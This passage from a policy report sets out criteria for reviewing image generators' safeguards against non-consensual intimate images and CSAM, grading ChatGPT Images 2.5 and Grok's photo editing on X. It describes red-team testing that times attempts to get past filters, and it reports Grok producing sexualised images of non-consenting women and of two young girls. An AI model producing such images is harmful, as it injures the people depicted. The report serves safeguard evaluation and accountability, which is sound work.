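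The removal duty applies to services that mainly host what their users post. X is one of these, so xAI's parent company has to remove reported pictures that Grok has posted there. ChatGPT mostly shows images to the person who asked for them, so the duty probably doesn't apply to it. If someone makes a fake with ChatGPT and posts it on X, the Act can punish that person and require X to take the picture down, but it requires nothing of OpenAI.

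More general laws put some pressure on American developers over releases. Federal law on CSAM applies to AI-made material, victims can sue, and states can use consumer protection law, as Virginia and Oregon are doing over Grok. All of these depend on someone showing, after a release, what went wrong. The EU's recital 12 gives companies a more direct answer than any federal statute about whether their filters are good enough before release.

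## What should a critical review of a release examine?

No regulator inspects an image generator before its release, so anyone judging the decision to release it has to rely on what the developer publishes and on outside tests. Without criteria, reviewers may mistake a long system card for strong evidence. Several published frameworks offer a starting point, although they are meant for AI or software in general.

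### Where the criteria come from

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers take five steps: state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is enough. Developers can use their usage policy for the first step. For example, the rule "Users may not make sexual images of real people without consent" becomes a testable requirement that the safeguards prevent users from making such images. The institute also wants developers to say what kind of offender they have in mind, since a bored teenager is much easier to stop than someone who knows how to get around filters.

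The last step can take the form of a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a definition quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a limit on expected harm. Hired testers then try to get forbidden answers and record how long it takes. From those times, the developer estimates how many real offenders would give up, and so how much risk the assistant adds. In simplified form:

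added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by increasing the time offenders need. Suppose an offender would need 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards takes another 30. Only people willing to spend 50 days would then have the same chance of success. If the estimated risk rises close to the limit after release, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

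This method is poorly suited to sexual images. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that take more than two weeks, but someone can make a sexual fake in a minute. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms to future work. A month is also far too long, because at the rate the New York Times measured on X in early January 2026, Grok would have posted about six million sexualised pictures of women in that time. Measuring how much effort a successful attempt takes is still useful, because ten minutes of refusals may be enough to stop someone acting on a whim.

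*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. The auditors establish what the product is for and who it could hurt, find out who is building it and how, collect the documents, test the product, and compare the results with the company's stated principles. The company may then abandon the product. In the paper's two invented examples, the company can go ahead with a photo booth that detects smiles after some changes, but may delay or cancel a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

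The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 41. These are the scores of four companies with well-known image generators:

| Company | Model scored | Total | Risks | Model safeguards | Monitoring after release |
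|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Midjourney's score is for an image generator, because Wan and colleagues assessed one leading model per company. The total score is also a poor guide to safeguards, since Google scored higher than OpenAI overall but much lower on all three safety topics. The companies' cooperation probably explains some of the differences in scores. Google and OpenAI submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to search for information about Midjourney and xAI. Stability AI didn't reply, and Adobe and Microsoft declined to take part.

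### Where the frameworks disagree

The frameworks differ on who should do the checking. Raji and colleagues favour insiders, because outsiders usually see only a system's outputs and often test it after it has hurt people, but they admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. The AI Security Institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Wan and colleagues count only public information. Insiders are best placed to find problems early, but readers can't rely on an audit they never see. Reviewers should therefore give credit for internal work only if the developer has published enough for others to check it.

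These approaches also define success differently. Wan and colleagues award points for disclosure, whatever it reveals, so a company whose published tests showed its safeguards failing half the time could earn the same point as a company with excellent safeguards. Raji and colleagues judge a product against the company's own principles, which may be weak. A safety case includes a limit on harm, which is more useful for deciding whether to release a product but takes a lot of guesswork, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

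Reviewers also have to decide how to combine the results. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' plans for catastrophic risks on 65 weighted criteria, whereas the transparency index counts every indicator equally. Weighting helps, but any total lets a company offset a serious weakness by doing well elsewhere. Good watermarking shouldn't compensate for having no way to withdraw the product, so it is better to report each result separately.

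### Eight questions

A reviewer can get most of what matters from eight questions:

1. Which harms did the developer name before testing?
2. What results would have delayed the release?
3. Which versions of the product did it test?
4. How often did the safeguards fail in each direction, and in how many attempts?
5. Who outside the company tested the product, and what were they free to publish?
6. What harm has the developer measured since release, and what did it do in response?
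7. Who can stop or reverse the release, and when has that happened?
8. What can the people shown in the pictures do?

None of these has a yes-or-no answer. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, because they turn a review into box-ticking.

### Before the tests

Before writing any test prompts, a developer should list the harms it is worried about and date the list. For sexual images, a useful list separates an invented nude from a fake of a real person, and a typed prompt from an uploaded photograph. It should also include harms that a nudity filter would miss, such as AI Forensics' example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. People from the groups most likely to be hurt should help write the list, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

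A developer can appear thorough by using broad categories. It can truthfully say it tested for "sexual content" even if nearly all its prompts concerned invented people. X was similarly vague in the risk assessments that EU law requires. It acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but, according to AI Forensics, did not explicitly mention Grok.

The developer should decide in advance which results would delay the release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that companies can make transparent release decisions by setting thresholds for how well safeguards must perform. Each serious harm needs its own threshold. The developer should also describe the test, because OpenAI's two published scores for Images 2.0 differ by almost a factor of two.

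Some thresholds sound strict but are nearly impossible to fail, such as a rule that a new model must not be significantly worse than the last. In OpenAI's September 2026 test, Images 2.0 failed on about four of 193 sexual prompts. A new model could have failed on those four and five others, more than double the number, without the difference being statistically significant. If the two models were equally safe, five differences would all favor the same model about 6% of the time, just as five coin tosses would all land the same way, and the usual cut-off is 5%. A better rule requires the developer to show that the failure rate is low. To show that it is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 prompts without a failure.

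### The tests themselves

Developers often sell one model in several forms with different safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends reporting on each major form separately. For example, OpenAI launched Images 2.5 in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, and offered two models through the API. If both models accept both of the API's filter settings, the API alone has four combinations to test.

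A company could test the strictest version of its generator, publish one figure and let readers assume that it applies to every version. Good evidence would be a table of the safeguards and test results for each version. A smaller test may be enough for versions that differ in only one safeguard.

The results should cover harmless requests that were blocked as well as harmful ones that got through. GovAI also asks for this, although its report is about biological misuse. Raji and colleagues treat the balance between the two errors as a question of values, so a company should explain its choice. A company could easily get a misleadingly low over-refusal rate by testing requests for landscapes and birthday cakes instead of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

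Readers need counts as well as percentages, and the number of comparisons the developer made. In its September results, OpenAI compared two new models with the old one on three outcomes, both overall and in nine categories, which makes 60 comparisons. It marked 12 as statistically significant and noted that it had not adjusted for the number of comparisons. If nothing had changed between the models, chance would have produced up to about three significant differences on average. Most of the 12 are therefore probably real, but a reader can't tell which, if any, arose by chance.

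Outside testers are most useful when they have a reason to succeed and can report what they find. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards, giving them at least the resources of a real offender, and avoiding testers who own shares in the company. The best evidence is a report that the testers publish themselves, and a favourable phrase quoted in the developer's announcement is much weaker. In the transparency index, five of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, disclosed whom they had hired to evaluate risks. None published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of the model's safeguards.

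### After release

A developer should measure harm after release and decide beforehand what level of harm will make it act. It could count violations in random samples of images, complaints from people shown in them, and the days between a complaint and a fix. The number of blocked requests is a poor measure, because it rises both when filters improve and when abuse spreads. OpenAI says it studied how harms occur when people use its image tools and now focuses its evaluations on harmful results. This is the right approach, but the company didn't publish any of the findings.

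Someone must also have the power to stop the product. The developer should say who that is and give an example of a release it delayed, restricted or withdrew for safety reasons. A committee may sound powerful when it can only advise, and a record of approvals is weak evidence that it can do more. If it has approved all 20 releases it has considered, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to as high as one in seven. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response to a failure in advance. If a company has never had to stop a product, a published account of such a drill would be useful evidence.

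Neither the AI Security Institute's five steps nor the 100 indicators in the transparency index include a remedy for the people shown in the pictures. A good remedy would include a complaint form open to non-users, a deadline for a reply, a block on further copies, and an attempt to trace the user responsible. Having a form proves little, but reviewers can test whether anyone answers it by filing complaints about pictures of consenting adults.

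X had a partial remedy before the Grok scandal. It blocked known intimate images using digital fingerprints from StopNCII, but this doesn't help with a new fake until someone submits it. xAI's terms made users responsible for what they produced with Grok. AI Forensics concluded in January 2026 that victims had no clear way to get a remedy.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Grok compared

The table applies the criteria to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It covers Images 2.5 at its launch in September 2026 and Grok's photo editing on X from December 2025 through January 2026. "Unmet" means that public evidence shows a failure, or that the developer didn't publish something it needed to. "Unknown" means that the developer may have done the work privately.

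| Criterion | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Grok's photo editing on X |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named before testing | Partly met: OpenAI named sexual deepfakes as a risk but gave them no separate test category | Partly met: X's risk assessments covered generative AI but did not explicitly mention Grok |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Unmet: none published for sexual images | Unmet: none published for sexual images |
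| Product tested as sold, in every version | Partly met: OpenAI tested both models with their filters but gave no results by product or filter setting | Unmet: no published tests, and Grok's website stayed much looser after the January restrictions |
| Both kinds of error, with sample sizes | Partly met: misses only, without counts | Unmet: neither |
| Independent testers free to publish | Unknown: OpenAI named none | Unknown: xAI named none |
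| Monitoring tied to outcomes | Partly met: OpenAI described its monitoring but published no outcomes | Unmet: abuse grew in public throughout December without a restriction |
| Power to stop, with evidence of use | Unknown: OpenAI named nobody for these harms | Partly met: X restricted the tool in January, after the damage |
| Remedy for people depicted | Unknown: OpenAI described none in the system card | Partly met: X blocked known intimate images, but victims had no clear path to a remedy |

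Neither release fully meets any of the criteria. OpenAI does better mainly because it published a system card with test results for its image tool. X had an unusually clear warning on December 28, when Grok's account posted an "apology" for having made sexualised images of two young girls, but X did not introduce its paywall until 12 days later.

The table grades the public evidence, so the products may differ more than their grades do. When Reuters reporters asked for sexualised pictures of people who had not consented, Grok usually made them, while an earlier version of ChatGPT refused every time. Grok is also rated "partly met" on the power to stop only because its owners had to respond to a crisis.

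Another reviewer might change a few of these marks. For the transparency index, two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree on one or two of the 16 marks here. The real number would probably be higher, because these criteria leave more room for judgement. A good review would use two scorers and then send the draft to the developer. After companies responded to the first draft of the index, their scores rose by almost ten points on average. OpenAI and xAI may have evidence that would settle some of the unknowns here.

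AI can help with the search for information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent and their own staff each search for information on six companies. On average, the agent found more than the staff on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its findings.

### Objections to this kind of review

A developer has good reason to withhold prompts that get past its safeguards and weaknesses it has not yet repaired, because publishing them could help people get around the safeguards. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold failure rates, sample sizes or the names of testers. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full argument with suitable outsiders and, where necessary, publishing a redacted version. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. They included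 Google and Anthropic, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Secrecy also wouldn't have protected Grok's victims, because users got the pictures with simple requests that anyone on X could read and copy. If a developer does need to keep a weakness secret, it should set a date for publishing it. Otherwise it could avoid disclosure by never fixing the weakness.

Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. People were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools when Images 2.5 launched (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools*). OpenAI gave a figure of 4 billion when it announced Images 2.6 in November. If the share of harmful requests and the failure rate stayed the same, the number of harmful images would have risen by up to a third without breaching a limit on the failure rate. A limit on the expected number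 of victims would account for this growth, though that number would be harder to estimate.

Developers should also revise their thresholds as models improve, and GovAI recommends specifying how the requirements will tighten. But a developer may be tempted to loosen a threshold after seeing a bad result. If it changes one then, it should publish the old threshold, the result and its reasons.

The most serious objection is that reviews become paperwork, and there are already signs of this. In April 2026, OpenAI described more convincing deepfakes as a new safety challenge for Images 2.0. In September, it used almost the same sentence for Images 2.5, again under the heading "New Safety Challenges". The warning may have been accurate both times, but readers couldn't tell from it how the risk had changed.

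Companies also seem less willing to answer outsiders' questions. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. One of those that declined said its team was too busy. The average score fell from 58 to 41 over the same period, but this is limited evidence of growing secrecy because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter.

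Raji and colleagues warn that audits can become reputation management, and want checklists tied to real failures. Reviewers can go further by asking for evidence that the developer has, for example, delayed a release, repaired a weakness or resolved a complaint. They can then check a few of these claims by repeating a test or speaking to the person who complained. A small developer may not have the staff to answer all eight questions in detail. Reviewers should expect the fullest answers from companies that let millions of people edit photographs, because these companies' tools can do the most harm and they can usually afford the work.
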